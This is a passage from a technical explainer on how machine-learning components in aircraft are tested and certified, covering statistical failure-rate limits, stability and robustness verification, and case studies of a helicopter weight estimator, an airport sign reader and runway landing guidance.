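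Repeated attempts raise the chance that a detector passes by luck, even if each attempt uses a new test set. Under N1, a detector that produces misleading outlines at a true rate of exactly 1% has a 2.9% chance of passing, which means doing so on four or fewer of 1,000 pictures. If a team tries 20 such detectors whose mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is about 44%. To keep that chance below 5%, the team would have to allow at most one misleading outline per attempt. A test report should therefore list the failed attempts as well as the final pass.

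### When service differs from the test

Every calculation so far assumes that the test pictures come from the same distribution as those in service. The National Academies describe three ways the training data can fail to match service. The data may cover parts of the operating conditions poorly, they may come from a simulator, or cases that were rare during training may become common later. The last is harmful because training tends to sacrifice performance on rare cases to improve it on common ones. Their example is a medical imaging system that moves from a university hospital to one with a very different mix of patients.

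A test set drawn from the same source as the training data will have the same gaps. If a share $s$ of service inputs comes from conditions missing from the test, and the component fails on a share $q$ of those, the overall failure rate is

$$(1-s)\,p + s\,q.$$

Suppose a very large test has established that $p$ is 1 in 1,000. If 1% of service inputs come from untested conditions and the component fails on 10% of those, the true failure rate is about 2 in 1,000. The lower the claimed rate, the fewer such inputs it takes to double it. If $p$ were one in a million, one input in 100,000 would be enough. Reweighting cannot correct for this, because untested conditions have no results to reweight.

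Göring and colleagues say that their method extends to such shifts because it still gives useful bounds on ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of photographs made to resemble the ImageNet set. But they rebuilt their classifier from labelled ImageNet-V2 pictures and tested it on others from the same collection, so the pictures used to build it and to test it have the same distribution. The margin between the measured error and the bound grew from about 2.2 percentage points on ImageNet to 5.5 on ImageNet-V2. They attribute the increase to a harder setting, but sample size explains nearly all of it, since they had about 10,000 ImageNet pictures for evaluation and only 2,000 from ImageNet-V2.

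### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

The number of tests is roughly three divided by the failure rate that the team wants to rule out. If the 100-aircraft fleet from earlier makes 400 approaches a day, failure-free testing at 95% confidence would take:

| Failure rate to rule out | Approaches without a failure | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 7.5 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 75 days |
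| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 2 years |
| 1 in 1 million | About 3 million | 20 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | About 3 billion | 20,500 years |

The last row is relevant because civil aviation commonly sets a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. An aircraft has many critical systems, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even one such system at that limit still has about a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

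In 1993, Butler and Finelli made the classic case against using testing to demonstrate very low failure rates, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A team running 10,000 copies at once would wait about 114 years on average for the first failure. If the system processes ten inputs per second, its failure rate per input must be below $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$.

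They also examined reliability growth models, which predict a repaired program's failure rate from its bug history. In one experiment, removing five bugs reduced a program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. They extrapolated that trend and found that the team would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Such extrapolation is even less reliable for a neural network, because retraining can also cause errors on inputs the network previously handled correctly.

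Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion from the Bayesian side, where test results update an initial belief. An observer who starts with no relevant knowledge and watches a system run for $t_0$ hours without a failure should put the chance of another $t$ failure-free hours at

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After 1,000 hours of operation without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours. An even chance of another billion requires either a billion failure-free hours already observed or strong reasons for confidence before the test began.

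Faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, as Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted in their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. The doubt is then whether the test equipment and the oracle are correct. If there is a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out a dangerous condition, running it for another billion hours won't reduce that chance. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the common belief that they had set a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 on what a team can show. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence the team has the resources to collect.

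Ashmore (2014) likewise argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Because quantifying it isn't always practical, standards are unlikely to require it, and a team that only follows the standards may miss a chance to reduce risk.

### Redundancy

Combining several moderately reliable components can make a system more reliable, but how much depends on whether they fail independently. Butler and Finelli give the example of three versions of a program that vote once per second, each failing on one execution in a million. If they fail independently, the probability that the system fails in a given hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

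In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Neural networks have the same problem when fog obscures the runway for all of them.

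The runway display is safe enough only if the comparison program misses at most 1 in 1,000 of the network's misleading outlines. To show this with 95% confidence, the engineers must test the program on 2,995 misleading outlines, and it must catch them all. If the network misleads on 1% of pictures, they need about 299,500 pictures to get that many outlines, almost exactly the number needed to test the whole system directly. The design makes the display safer, but it saves testing only if the engineers can get misleading outlines with fewer pictures, for instance by shifting correct outlines. They then have to argue that the program catches real mistakes as reliably as artificial ones.

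Littlewood and Strigini describe another option, which is to pair a complex channel with one simple enough that it may contain no faults. If the chance that the comparison program contains any fault is at most 1%, the engineers can multiply the network's failure rate by 1% without assuming that the two fail independently. The argument covers only faults in the program, so a wrong satellite position could still let a misleading outline through.

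### Monitoring, prior evidence and service data

Monitors can reduce how much the test set must cover by blocking inputs unlike those tested. Sahu and Carlan recommend them for the many inputs that remain untested however much the test data improves. But monitors also have an error rate. The National Academies explain that a network learns to represent only the features it needs for its training task. If a new kind of object differs from familiar ones only in features the network hasn't learned, the network may represent it as something familiar, and a monitor that relies on those representations will miss it.

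A development method's past successes are limited evidence that its next system will be reliable. If we start with no knowledge of the method's success rate and it then produces $n$ highly reliable systems in $n$ attempts, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one a $(n+1)/(n+2)$ chance of success. After ten successes, the chance of failure is still 1 in 12, or about 8%, even if the next project is similar. Mathematical proof can provide much stronger evidence for ordinary software, but it applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may be wrong. The National Academies found that formal methods do not scale to large networks, so engineers must rely on testing.

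A learned component therefore depends more on statistical evidence than ordinary software does, at every assurance level. The industry standard's cap at level C seems sensible because a large test or a few years of service could verify the failure limits for that level, but would be too little to verify those for level A. Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that, even for conventional systems, expensive analyses used to support claims that accidents are extremely improbable are often wrong.

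Service data grow with the fleet and come from real conditions, but they arrive after people have begun to depend on the system. Littlewood and Strigini, summarising their 1993 paper, later wrote that society can set less stringent requirements for the early part of a system's life, provided that it treats this openly as a decision about acceptable risk. Airlines could at first use the runway detector only in good weather, with a crew that checks every outline against the view outside, and relax these limits as failure-free approaches accumulate. If the developers retrain the network after 200,000 approaches, those approaches are direct evidence about the old network only. The developers can still run the recorded pictures through the new network, as long as they kept those pictures out of its training data.

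## How are stability and robustness tested?

A detector can be right on 99% of unseen pictures and still change its answer when camera noise alters a picture slightly. Engineers call such a detector unstable. If it fails in fog, or when an attacker projects a pattern onto the ground, it isn't robust. EASA divides the subject into several objectives:

| Property | Objective | What varies | Test inputs |
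|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the learning algorithm | LM-11 | Training data, random seed, training settings | One fixed nominal set for all the retrained models |
| Stability of the trained model | LM-12 | The input, through ordinary fluctuations such as sensor noise | Nominal and boundary inputs |
| Robustness of the trained model | LM-13 | The input, through adverse conditions | Boundary, out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs |
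| Preservation of both after implementation | IMP-09, IMP-10 | The model's form and hardware | As for LM-12 and LM-13, but without adversarial inputs |

The inputs for LM-11 are a suggestion, because EASA does not specify any.

The draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3 (2025) treats stability as one form of robustness, as European space engineers do. It distinguishes robustness inside the intended domain, including robustness to adversarial inputs, from robustness outside that domain. NASA's *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat et al., 2024) discusses generalisation and robustness together, as confidence in a model when its inputs are unseen, disturbed or unexpected.

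### Stability as a formula

Engineers describe the stability of a model $f$ at an input $x$ with a limit $\delta$ on the input change and a limit $\varepsilon$ on the output change. For every input $x'$,

$$\|x'-x\|<\delta \;\Rightarrow\; \|f(x')-f(x)\|<\varepsilon.$$

The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) follows ISO/IEC usage, calling this condition "sensitivity" and using "stability" to mean that the output does not change at all. That definition of stability suits a decision such as whether to report a runway.

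The value of $\varepsilon$ comes from the requirement. For the runway detector, the requirement allows corners to be up to 8 pixels off, so if an outline is already 5 pixels off on a clean picture, noise must move it by less than 3 pixels.

The value of $\delta$ comes from the sensor noise listed in the ODD. An invented network, small enough to check by hand, shows how. Its inputs are the contrast of the runway's left edge, $a$, and of its right edge, $b$, both in grey levels. It calculates

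$$h_1=\max(0,\;a+b-40),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;a-b),\qquad s=h_1-2h_2$$

and reports a runway if the score $s$ is above zero. According to the ODD, camera noise shifts each contrast with a standard deviation of 2 grey levels. The engineers set $\delta$ at three standard deviations, or 6. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed, at least one of them exceeds 6 on about one picture in 185.

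| $a$ | $b$ | Score | Lowest score within 6 grey levels | Change needed to flip the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46 | 48 | 24 | 12 |
| 50 | 40 | 30 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 50 | 31 | 3 | −21 | 0.75 |

In each row, raising $a$ and lowering $b$ gives the lowest score. The picture with $b = 31$ is so close to the decision boundary that no useful $\delta$ exists for it, since noise routinely exceeds 0.75 grey levels. Retraining can move the boundary but not remove it, because a score that is positive for some inputs and negative for others must cross zero somewhere between them.

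Engineers can miss this problem if they apply the formula to the score instead of the decision. Shifting both contrasts by less than 6 always changes this network's score by less than 24, so the network meets the condition with $\varepsilon = 24$ at every input, including the one where its decision flips.

LM-12 covers the whole ODD, so it would be impossible to require that the decision never change. A more useful requirement would set different limits for different kinds of change. If noise turns a correct outline into "no runway", the pilots only lose the display for a moment, so the team could allow this on a small share of pictures. The team would set a much stricter limit on changes that produce a misleading outline.

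For a whole picture, $\delta$ also depends on how engineers measure the size of a change. They often use the largest change in any one pixel. If a picture has 1,024 by 768 pixels and each has noise with a standard deviation of 2 grey levels, $\delta$ must be about 11 for 99% of noisy pictures to stay within it. But that limit also allows pictures in which every pixel on the runway is 11 levels darker and every pixel on the grass is 11 levels lighter, which random noise would practically never produce.

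### What each procedure can show

| Procedure | Main objective | Where the result holds |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | LM-11 | On average, over training runs and pictures |
| Sampling small changes | LM-12 | For most changes around a tested picture |
| Graded corruption | LM-13 | On average, at each severity |
| Search for worst cases | LM-13 | At one point, if the search finds a failure |
| Formal verification | LM-12 and LM-13 | For every change in the neighbourhood of a picture |

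**Retraining.** EASA lists replaced data points, noise, wrong labels and random starting weights among the sources of instability in training. The team therefore retrains the detector with new seeds and altered data. One way to alter the data is the bootstrap, which ISO/IEC also describes. The team draws examples at random from the training set, with replacement, to build a new set of the same size. About 63% of the original examples appear in the new set at least once. For the runway detector, each example drawn should be a whole approach instead of a single frame.

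The MLEAP Consortium defines a learning algorithm as stable if training sets with enough examples in common produce models whose performance differs by less than $\varepsilon$. The definition uses performance because the randomness of training makes comparing weights directly unsuitable. Some variation between models is due to chance. If every retrained detector produces a misleading outline on 1% of pictures, the number of misleading outlines in 1,000 pictures will average 10, with a standard deviation of about 3. Counts between 5 and 15 are therefore unremarkable, but a seed that produces 40 needs an explanation.

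However, the algorithm would count as perfectly stable under this definition even if two detectors each misled on 10 of 1,000 pictures, with none of those pictures in common. If one detector replaced the other, its failures would surprise pilots who had learned where the old one fails. The team should therefore also count the pictures on which the detectors disagree, which requires no labels. It can do all this on the validation set and leave the test set unused.

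**Sampling small changes.** Testers make many copies of a picture, add different simulated noise to each, and compare the outputs. If none of 299 noisy copies changes the decision, they can be 95% confident that less than 1% of noise patterns would change it for that picture. In the small network, noise flips the decision about 32% of the time at $b = 31$, so the display would flicker. At $b = 40$, noise flips it about one time in a million.

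Random sampling is a poor way to find the worst case in a large image, because random changes mostly cancel out. If the score is equally sensitive to all 786,432 pixels, shifting each by one grey level in the most harmful direction moves the score about 887 times as far as random noise with a standard deviation of one level. This matters a great deal for LM-13, where someone may choose the change deliberately, but not for LM-12 if the fluctuations in service are random.

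In **graded corruption**, testers apply fog, blur or another disturbance at increasing severity and measure performance at each level, using the off-nominal set described earlier. In the MLEAP Consortium's description, an expert then looks at pictures from the levels where performance is inadequate and judges whether they are still realistic.

ISO/IEC offers a pass criterion based on the drop in performance between normal and abnormal conditions, with a limit that the team sets in advance. This criterion is poor on its own because it can pass a worse detector and fail a better one. With a limit of two percentage points, a detector that misses 20% of runways in clear air and 21% in fog would pass, while one that misses 1% in clear air and 4% in fog would fail. The team therefore also needs a limit on the error rate in fog.

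The usual algorithm for finding worst cases, projected gradient descent, calculates how each pixel affects the score and shifts every pixel slightly in the harmful direction. It then reduces any shift larger than $\delta$ to $\delta$ and repeats. In the small network, it would raise $a$ and lower $b$. Starting from $b = 40$, shifts of up to 6 reduce the score only to 6, but shifts of up to 8 reduce it to −2 and flip the decision.

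Anyone can confirm a failure found this way by running the network on the altered input, but an unsuccessful search is weak evidence that no failure exists. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results on a benchmark of 60 checks with deliberately hidden counterexamples, which are inputs that violate the stated property. The tool α,β-CROWN found 45 of them, NeuralSAT 13 and PyRAT 7.

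EASA suggests adding the harmful inputs to the training data and retraining the model. The team then has to search again. The search should also cover what an attacker can control. An attacker on the ground can choose the position, size and brightness of a projected pattern, but can't set individual pixels in the aircraft's camera image.

### Proving stability in a neighbourhood

A verification tool tries to prove that no change within the limit alters the decision. In the small network, with $b = 40$ and $\delta = 6$, $a$ lies between 44 and 56 and $b$ between 34 and 46, so $h_1$ is at least $44+34-40=38$ and $h_2$ is at most $56-34=22$. The score is therefore at least $38-2\times22=-6$, a bound that doesn't rule out a failure.

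This bound is too pessimistic because it uses $a=44$ for $h_1$ and $a=56$ for $h_2$ at the same time. If the tool splits the range of $a$ at 48 and 52, the lower bounds for the three parts are 10, 6 and 2. All are above zero, so the decision is stable. The best tools calculate much tighter bounds, but they still split the problem when a bound is inconclusive, and the number of parts can grow very quickly in a large network.

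Eleven teams entered the 2026 competition, up from eight in the previous one, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A tool solves a check by either proving the property or finding a counterexample. These are some of the 2026 results that Ladner and colleagues report:

| Network | Parameters | Allowed change | Checks solved by the best tool |
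|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | A range for each of five inputs | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | Often 5–40% in 2 to 16 sensor inputs | 62 of 62 |
| Photograph classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | From one pixel to the whole picture | 18 of 18 |
| Indoor object recognition (MetaRoom) | 0.5–7.4 million | Camera movement of about 0.01 mm or 0.00025° | 99 of 100 |
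| Small-picture classifiers trained for verification | Not stated | 1 to 8 grey levels in every pixel | 38 of 60 |

Whether verification is possible now depends at least as much on the number of inputs and the size of the allowed change as on the number of parameters. Tools can cover large parts of an ODD when there are five inputs, but with a camera they can prove stability only around individual pictures, and often only for tiny changes. An airliner approaching at 70 metres per second moves 0.01 mm in about 0.14 microseconds.

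The organisers chose many of the 60 checks in the last row for their difficulty, so 63% understates what the tools can normally do. α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 of the 60,000 checks from which the organisers chose these 60, with 1,000 seconds allowed for each. But the networks had lost much of their accuracy in being made easier to verify. One of these networks classified only 57% of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, whereas ordinary networks get about 95% right. For 35% of the photographs, the tool also proved that no change of up to 8 grey levels would alter the correct answer.

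A team can use local stability proofs to make a statistical claim about the ODD. If it proves local stability for 960 of 1,000 independent nominal pictures, it can be 95% confident that a proof would succeed for at least about 94.8% of pictures from the same distribution. The component may be unstable around the other 40, or they may be too hard for the tool.

The tools also make mistakes. In the competition's main track, the organisers counted 94 results from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, as incorrect or missing the required counterexample, compared with one from α,β-CROWN, the winner. On a set of small image transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 checks, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may be better at this task, but a false proof would be hard to detect because the benchmark's designers had removed the pictures for which they could find counterexamples. Ladner and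 colleagues want tools eventually to produce proofs that can be checked separately. Until then, an applicant should at least confirm important results with a second tool.

### After the model moves to the aircraft

Results for the trained model may not hold for the version on the aircraft's computer, where rounding can move the decision boundary. If conversion changed the weight 2 in the small network to 2.2, the score at $b = 31$ would fall from 3 to −0.8, and the network would stop reporting that runway even without noise. At $b = 40$, the lowest score within 6 grey levels would fall from 6 to 1.6 but stay positive, so the decision would remain stable.

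The engineers can reuse the earlier stability proof if they show that conversion changes the score by less than 6 throughout the neighbourhood of the picture with $b = 40$. Comparing the two versions only on the original test pictures is not enough, because the proof also covers all the altered pictures around them.

Under IMP-06, the applicant lists the properties that conversion must preserve and checks that they are preserved. EASA expects this to require special methods, such as formal methods. IMP-09 and IMP-10 call for stability and robustness tests on the converted model. Under IMP-07, the applicant normally also analyses the differences between the training and verification platforms, but can skip this analysis by verifying all the model's properties on the target platform.

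Many formal verification tools assume exact arithmetic, but real computers round. Ladner and colleagues found that a counterexample very close to a decision boundary could be valid or invalid depending on how the software performed the calculation. A proof with a margin smaller than the rounding error therefore gives little evidence of how the component will behave on the aircraft's computer.

### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

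The ISO/IEC series on the robustness of neural networks applies to all industries. Part 1 gives an overview and a six-step process: state the goals, plan the tests, run them, analyse the results, interpret them and decide. Part 2, published in 2023, covers formal methods. Part 3 covers statistical methods and was open for comment as a draft international standard in December 2025.

Under that draft, teams must define the intended domain and the disturbances, and justify their thresholds. They must test meaningful combinations of disturbances and, where possible, each disturbance separately. After deployment, they repeat the assessment regularly with new data from service. The draft leaves the thresholds to the team, so two suppliers could both follow it and accept very different failure rates. It also warns that some measures, such as estimates of the smallest harmful change, are suitable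 only for comparing models, so a team shouldn't use them as pass criteria.

### Do small pixel changes predict anything about fog?

A common objection to much of this work is that fog and glare cause large pixel changes, not small ones. A calculation for haze supports this objection. Meteorologists define visibility roughly as the distance at which 5% of the light from a beam remains. At the ODD's minimum visibility of 5,000 metres, about 17% of the runway's own light reaches a camera 3,000 metres away, and haze supplies the rest. If the runway has a brightness of 120 grey levels and the haze 220, the runway's pixels rise to about 203. This change of 83 levels is about ten times the largest in the small-picture checks. Visibility would have to be over 100 kilometres for haze to change those pixels by no more than 8 levels.

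Dario and colleagues' experiment with filtered runway pictures also supports the objection. Their detector made more errors with the lightest noise than in the heaviest fog, so its weakness under noise was a poor guide to its performance in fog. Because they tested only one detector, however, they could not show whether a detector that tolerates more noise also tends to tolerate more fog.

In the MetaRoom benchmark, however, a proof about pixels also covers real camera movement, though only a minute amount. The researchers calculated the range of values that each pixel takes as the camera moves, and the tools then checked every picture within those ranges. The objection is also much weaker for components that receive sensor readings instead of pictures. For the network that estimates an aircraft part's remaining life, a 5% error in a reading is itself a realistic disturbance.

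Researchers can also verify larger changes by describing them with a few numbers. One benchmark in the competition joins an image generator to a network that estimates the distance to the vehicle in the generated picture. Four numbers control the surroundings, and the tools check a range for each of those numbers instead of for every pixel. The best tools solved 20 of 21 checks, proving 8 and finding counterexamples for 12. Engineers could treat fog the same way by varying a number for visibility. The proof would apply only to fog that the generator can produce.

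A team can investigate the objection for its own detector with little extra work. The retraining for LM-11 leaves the team with perhaps twenty versions of the detector, and it can check whether the versions that tolerate the most noise also make the fewest errors in fog. If they don't, the team has no reason to count noise tests as evidence about fog.

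## What happened when engineers carried out the whole process?

Engineers at Airbus Helicopters and ONERA, France's aerospace research centre, have taken a machine-learning component from written requirements to tests on aircraft computers. Earlier teams built an airport sign reader, which they tested mostly in a simulator, and a landing aid, which they tested in flight.

### A helicopter weight estimator

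Helicopters have no weight sensor, so operators estimate the weight by adding up cautious figures for the airframe, crew, fuel and load. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that estimates the weight from how the helicopter flies at take-off. Its inputs are 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power, each sampled 25 times at half-second intervals. The data come from Airbus helicopters in service. The engineers assume level C.

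| Property | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | Below 3% of maximum take-off weight | 1.9% |
| Explained variance ($R^2$) | Above 80% | 84.9% |
| Generalisation | With 99% probability, both figures for the whole ODD lie within 5% of their test values | Mean error below 2.0%, $R^2$ above 82.8% |
| Stability | Changing every input by the smallest step the computer can represent moves the output by less than a thousandth of its range | Met with 32-bit floating-point numbers and 16-bit integers |
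| Robustness | No calculation inside the network leaves its specified range | Met |
| Replication | The aircraft computer gives exactly the same output as the trained model | Met in 8 of 9 configurations |

An $R^2$ of 84.9% means that the network's squared errors added up to 15.1% of the total from always guessing the average weight.

For the generalisation result, the team used the bootstrap to see how much the average errors varied over 10,000 resamples of its 2,110 test recordings. As a second check, it calculated the number of recordings needed:

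$$n > \left(\frac{2.576\,\sigma}{0.05 \times \text{MAE}}\right)^2$$

Here MAE is the mean error and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the absolute errors. Valot and colleagues report a $\sigma$ of 0.05 and a minimum of 1,811 recordings. But with that $\sigma$ and a mean error of 0.019, the formula gives about 18,400. The mean error and $\sigma$ are probably on different scales, with the mean error as a share of maximum weight and $\sigma$ as a share of the much smaller range between empty and maximum weight. The resampling supports this explanation, because if $\sigma$ were 5% of maximum weight, 2,110 recordings would put the upper limit for the mean error near 2.2%, not below 2.0%.

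Both calculations treat the recordings as independent. If many of them came from the same few helicopters, the evidence is weaker than it looks.

The accuracy requirements also limit only average errors. Twenty of the 2,110 estimates could be off by 15% of maximum weight without contradicting any of the results. The requirements also treat overestimates and underestimates alike, although underestimating a helicopter's weight is more dangerous.

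"Stability" here covers rounding errors but not sensor noise, so it is much narrower than in EASA's objectives. The test adds the same tiny amount to all 350 input numbers, although the worst case may raise some and lower others. The requirement applies to every possible input, but the team checked it only on samples.

"Robustness" means freedom from overflow. A 16-bit integer can hold numbers up to 32,767, and on many processors adding 1 to that gives −32,768, so an overflow could make a heavy helicopter look very light. The original network's internal memory could grow without limit. The engineers limited the quantities that feed it to at most 1, so 25 steps can raise it to at most 25. They used interval bounds to prove that every intermediate result fits its number format, for all inputs within their ranges. Such bounds are often too loose to prove that a decision is stable, but here they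 only have to stay below the format's limit.

Only one configuration failed the replication test. Its compiler merged multiplications and additions into single steps, which round once instead of twice. Turning off this merging restored an exact match. Exact replication lets the team apply its accuracy results to the aircraft version, although the team compared the outputs only on the test set.

Off-nominal testing was limited. The team planned out-of-range tests only for the code that rescales the inputs. It wrote a requirement for flagging inputs from outside the ODD, but reports no test of it. The design also includes a detector for unfamiliar inputs, but the paper leaves it out. The detector is an unsupervised learned model, a type that ED-324 does not yet cover. The results therefore don't show what the estimator would do if, for example, an airspeed sensor got stuck at a plausible value.

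### An airport sign reader

An earlier case shows how much can depend on the wording of a pass criterion. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel designed a network that finds airport signs in pictures from a taxiing aircraft's camera. In its simplest form, the system would read each sign aloud to pilots who can also see it themselves, so level D is enough. The researchers, from the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames Research Center, used the flight simulator FlightGear to make pictures of four US airports. They kept 500 and randomly assigned 30% to the test set, so the same sign could appear in both training and test pictures.

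The requirement is an average "precision" above 95%. A detection is correct if the network identifies the type of sign correctly and its box overlaps the labelled one by more than 50%. Dmitriev and colleagues calculate "precision" by dividing the number of correct detections by the number of signs in the pictures, a ratio usually called recall. This ratio ignores false detections, so a network that found every sign would score 100% even if it also reported ten signs that weren't there in each picture.

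A separate robustness set contains pictures taken in low light or poor visibility, and pictures of objects with text that aren't signs. If a picture has no sign, the network must detect nothing. If a sign is hard to see, the network may either detect nothing or detect the sign correctly. The rule is sensible for each picture, but a network that never detected anything would score 100% on this set, and only the nominal test would reveal the problem.

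At first, the network did worse on the test set than on the validation set. The team examined the failures, corrected errors in the data, added training pictures and tested again until the network passed. By then, the test set had in effect become a second validation set.

The researchers also tested the network on about 50 frames from real videos, such as cockpit footage on YouTube. The combined score for simulated and real pictures was over 99%. But even a perfect score on 50 independent pictures would show only that the miss rate is below 5.8%, with 95% confidence, which falls just short of the requirement. The researchers later trained the network further on the real frames, so those frames can't be used to test the resulting network.

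Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, then aimed for level C, with a version that could warn the crew or brake the aircraft. This time they wrote explicit requirements for the data:

| Parameter | Values that the datasets must contain |
|---|---|
| Airport | San Francisco, Boston, San Diego |
| Weather | Fair, rain, snow, fog |
| Time of day | Dawn, morning, afternoon, dusk |
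| Distance | 10–12, 12–14 and 14–16 metres |
| Camera height | 1.0–1.3, 1.3–1.6 and 1.6–1.9 metres |
| Lateral offset from the sign | 0–0.7, 0.7–1.4 and 1.4–2 metres |

A tool links every picture to the data requirements it meets. It uses these links to produce a traceability matrix and a histogram of how many pictures meet each requirement. Reviewers use the matrix to check a sample of the pictures. The histogram would make it obvious if, for example, there were no pictures in snow.

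The table's 20 values form 1,296 combinations, so the 500 FlightGear pictures could cover at most 39% of them. The requirements also give no proportions, so reviewers have no standard for judging whether the set is representative.

A bigger problem is that the system has to recognise signs up to 75 metres away, but the data requirements stop at 16 metres. Fog and snow are also misclassified. The system's requirements still specify clear visibility, but the second version treats poor visibility as ordinary data, whereas the first put it in the robustness set. The paper gives no separate pass criterion for it.

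Level C normally requires statement coverage, which means little for a neural network. The team therefore ran two level D networks side by side and compared their outputs. Different people built the two networks, using different architectures and programming languages, and trained them on images from different simulators. If the networks report different sign types, or if their bounding boxes overlap too little, a monitor marks the output as invalid.

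The researchers measure overlap as shared area divided by combined area, and set the minimum at 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. At that setting, two equal-sized boxes still count as agreeing when one is shifted sideways by half its width. On the curve they fitted to the measured overlaps, only about 2% of pairs fall below 0.32. A stricter minimum of about 0.39 would probably also have kept availability near 95%, if the networks rarely disagreed about the type of sign.

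The case for level C depends on how often both networks make the same mistake, which the paper doesn't report. Separately written programs tend to fail on the same hard inputs, and both networks learned from the same three airports.

The second network achieved an average precision of 100% on its test set. This is weak evidence of how it would perform on real runways, because the training and test pictures came from one simulator and the same few airports, and the second study reports no test on real pictures. The team also measured how much the network's boxes overlapped with the first network's on pictures from the other simulator, which gives some indication of how it performs on unfamiliar pictures. The average overlap was only 0.66. The researchers leave stability, robustness and out-of-distribution detection to future work.

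### Landing guidance in flight

Daedalean's first joint project with EASA ran from July 2019 to March 2020, used the company's landing aid as its example, and produced the W-shaped process. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) write in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* that the second project covered a system that detects other aircraft. EASA acknowledged that the first project relied on certain assumptions and a specific use case.

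*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a later project with the US FAA that included flight tests. One neural network finds the runway in a camera image, and another estimates six numbers that describe the runway's shape in the image. Ordinary software uses these numbers and the runway's width from a database to calculate the aircraft's position, then smooths the result over time. The system is meant to work from 2 to 0.3 nautical miles before the runway, with visibility over 4 kilometres and the sun at least 5° above the horizon.

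The team labelled over 200,000 real pictures from 14 airports and added more than 30,000 synthetic ones. Its validation sets differ in how closely they resemble the training data:

| Validation set | Errors of the second network |
|---|---|
| Random frames, often a fraction of a second from a training frame | Slight bias in two of the six numbers |
| Whole approaches to runways in the training data | Slightly larger systematic errors at one airfield |
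| Approaches to runways missing from the training data | Wider spread and a shifted average |

(A further set of synthetic pictures showed no noticeable bias.) This design is very good because it shows how performance falls as the runways become less familiar. A single random split would have given only the first row. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the network had memorised some aspects of the training runways. They did not collect a test set, partly because of the cost and partly because the system was still in development, so they used the validation data instead.

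In March 2021, the team flew 18 approaches in Florida with FAA staff on board. On two of the four approaches to a runway missing from the training data, a parallel runway came into view first, and the system failed to lock on to the correct one. Its estimated uncertainty was so high that it gave no guidance. It did well on all three approaches to the parallel runway, which was also missing from the training data, despite severe sun glare. On one of these, it put the aircraft slightly too close and too low because the database had the wrong runway width, an error that a test of the network alone would have missed.

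Eighteen approaches are a demonstration and not a statistical test. Even 18 successes would support only a failure rate below about 15%.

The flights included some off-nominal conditions. Sharp turns made the system lose the runway for a few seconds, because the onboard computer could run the first network only once every 1.4 seconds. During the last landing, the light was well below the system's limit, and the system gave no guidance. This was the right response, but it happened only because the network couldn't find a runway. FAA pilots reported that in evening conditions they could still see the runway when the system did not detect it. Between airports, the system also briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway.

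An out-of-distribution detector might have rejected the river, but it was unfinished, and the team left it off during the flights. In tests on recorded pictures, the detector for the second network accepted 96.4% of the genuine runway pictures, and 98.6% of the pictures it accepted were genuine. All the off-nominal pictures in that test were false detections by the first network, so the result doesn't cover fog or a damaged camera.

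To measure coverage, the team divided three position parameters into ten bins each, which gave 1,000 cells. The training and validation pictures filled about 700 of them. Most of the empty cells represent approaches that would be dangerous to fly, and the team suggests filling them with synthetic or altered pictures. It also found too few bad-weather pictures, and none of deserts or of runways wider than 50 metres.

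Balduzzi and colleagues then calculated the performance guarantee they would get if a million test pictures produced the same errors as the validation set. The true average error in each of the six numbers would almost certainly be within 0.03 of the measured average, in units of the network's own estimated standard deviation. They estimated that collecting a million pictures would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, and that labelling them would take 20 people six weeks.

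The calculation is too optimistic in two ways. It leaves out a runway on which the errors were clearly biased, even though a guarantee matters most on new runways. It also treats the frames as independent, but in one plotted example the errors had a correlation time of up to 1.6 seconds, or about nine frames. With that much correlation, a million frames would be equivalent to roughly 110,000 independent ones, and the margin would be three times as wide.

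### How the cases compare

| Case | Source of test data | How the team specified the distribution | Off-nominal inputs tested | What stayed unproven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
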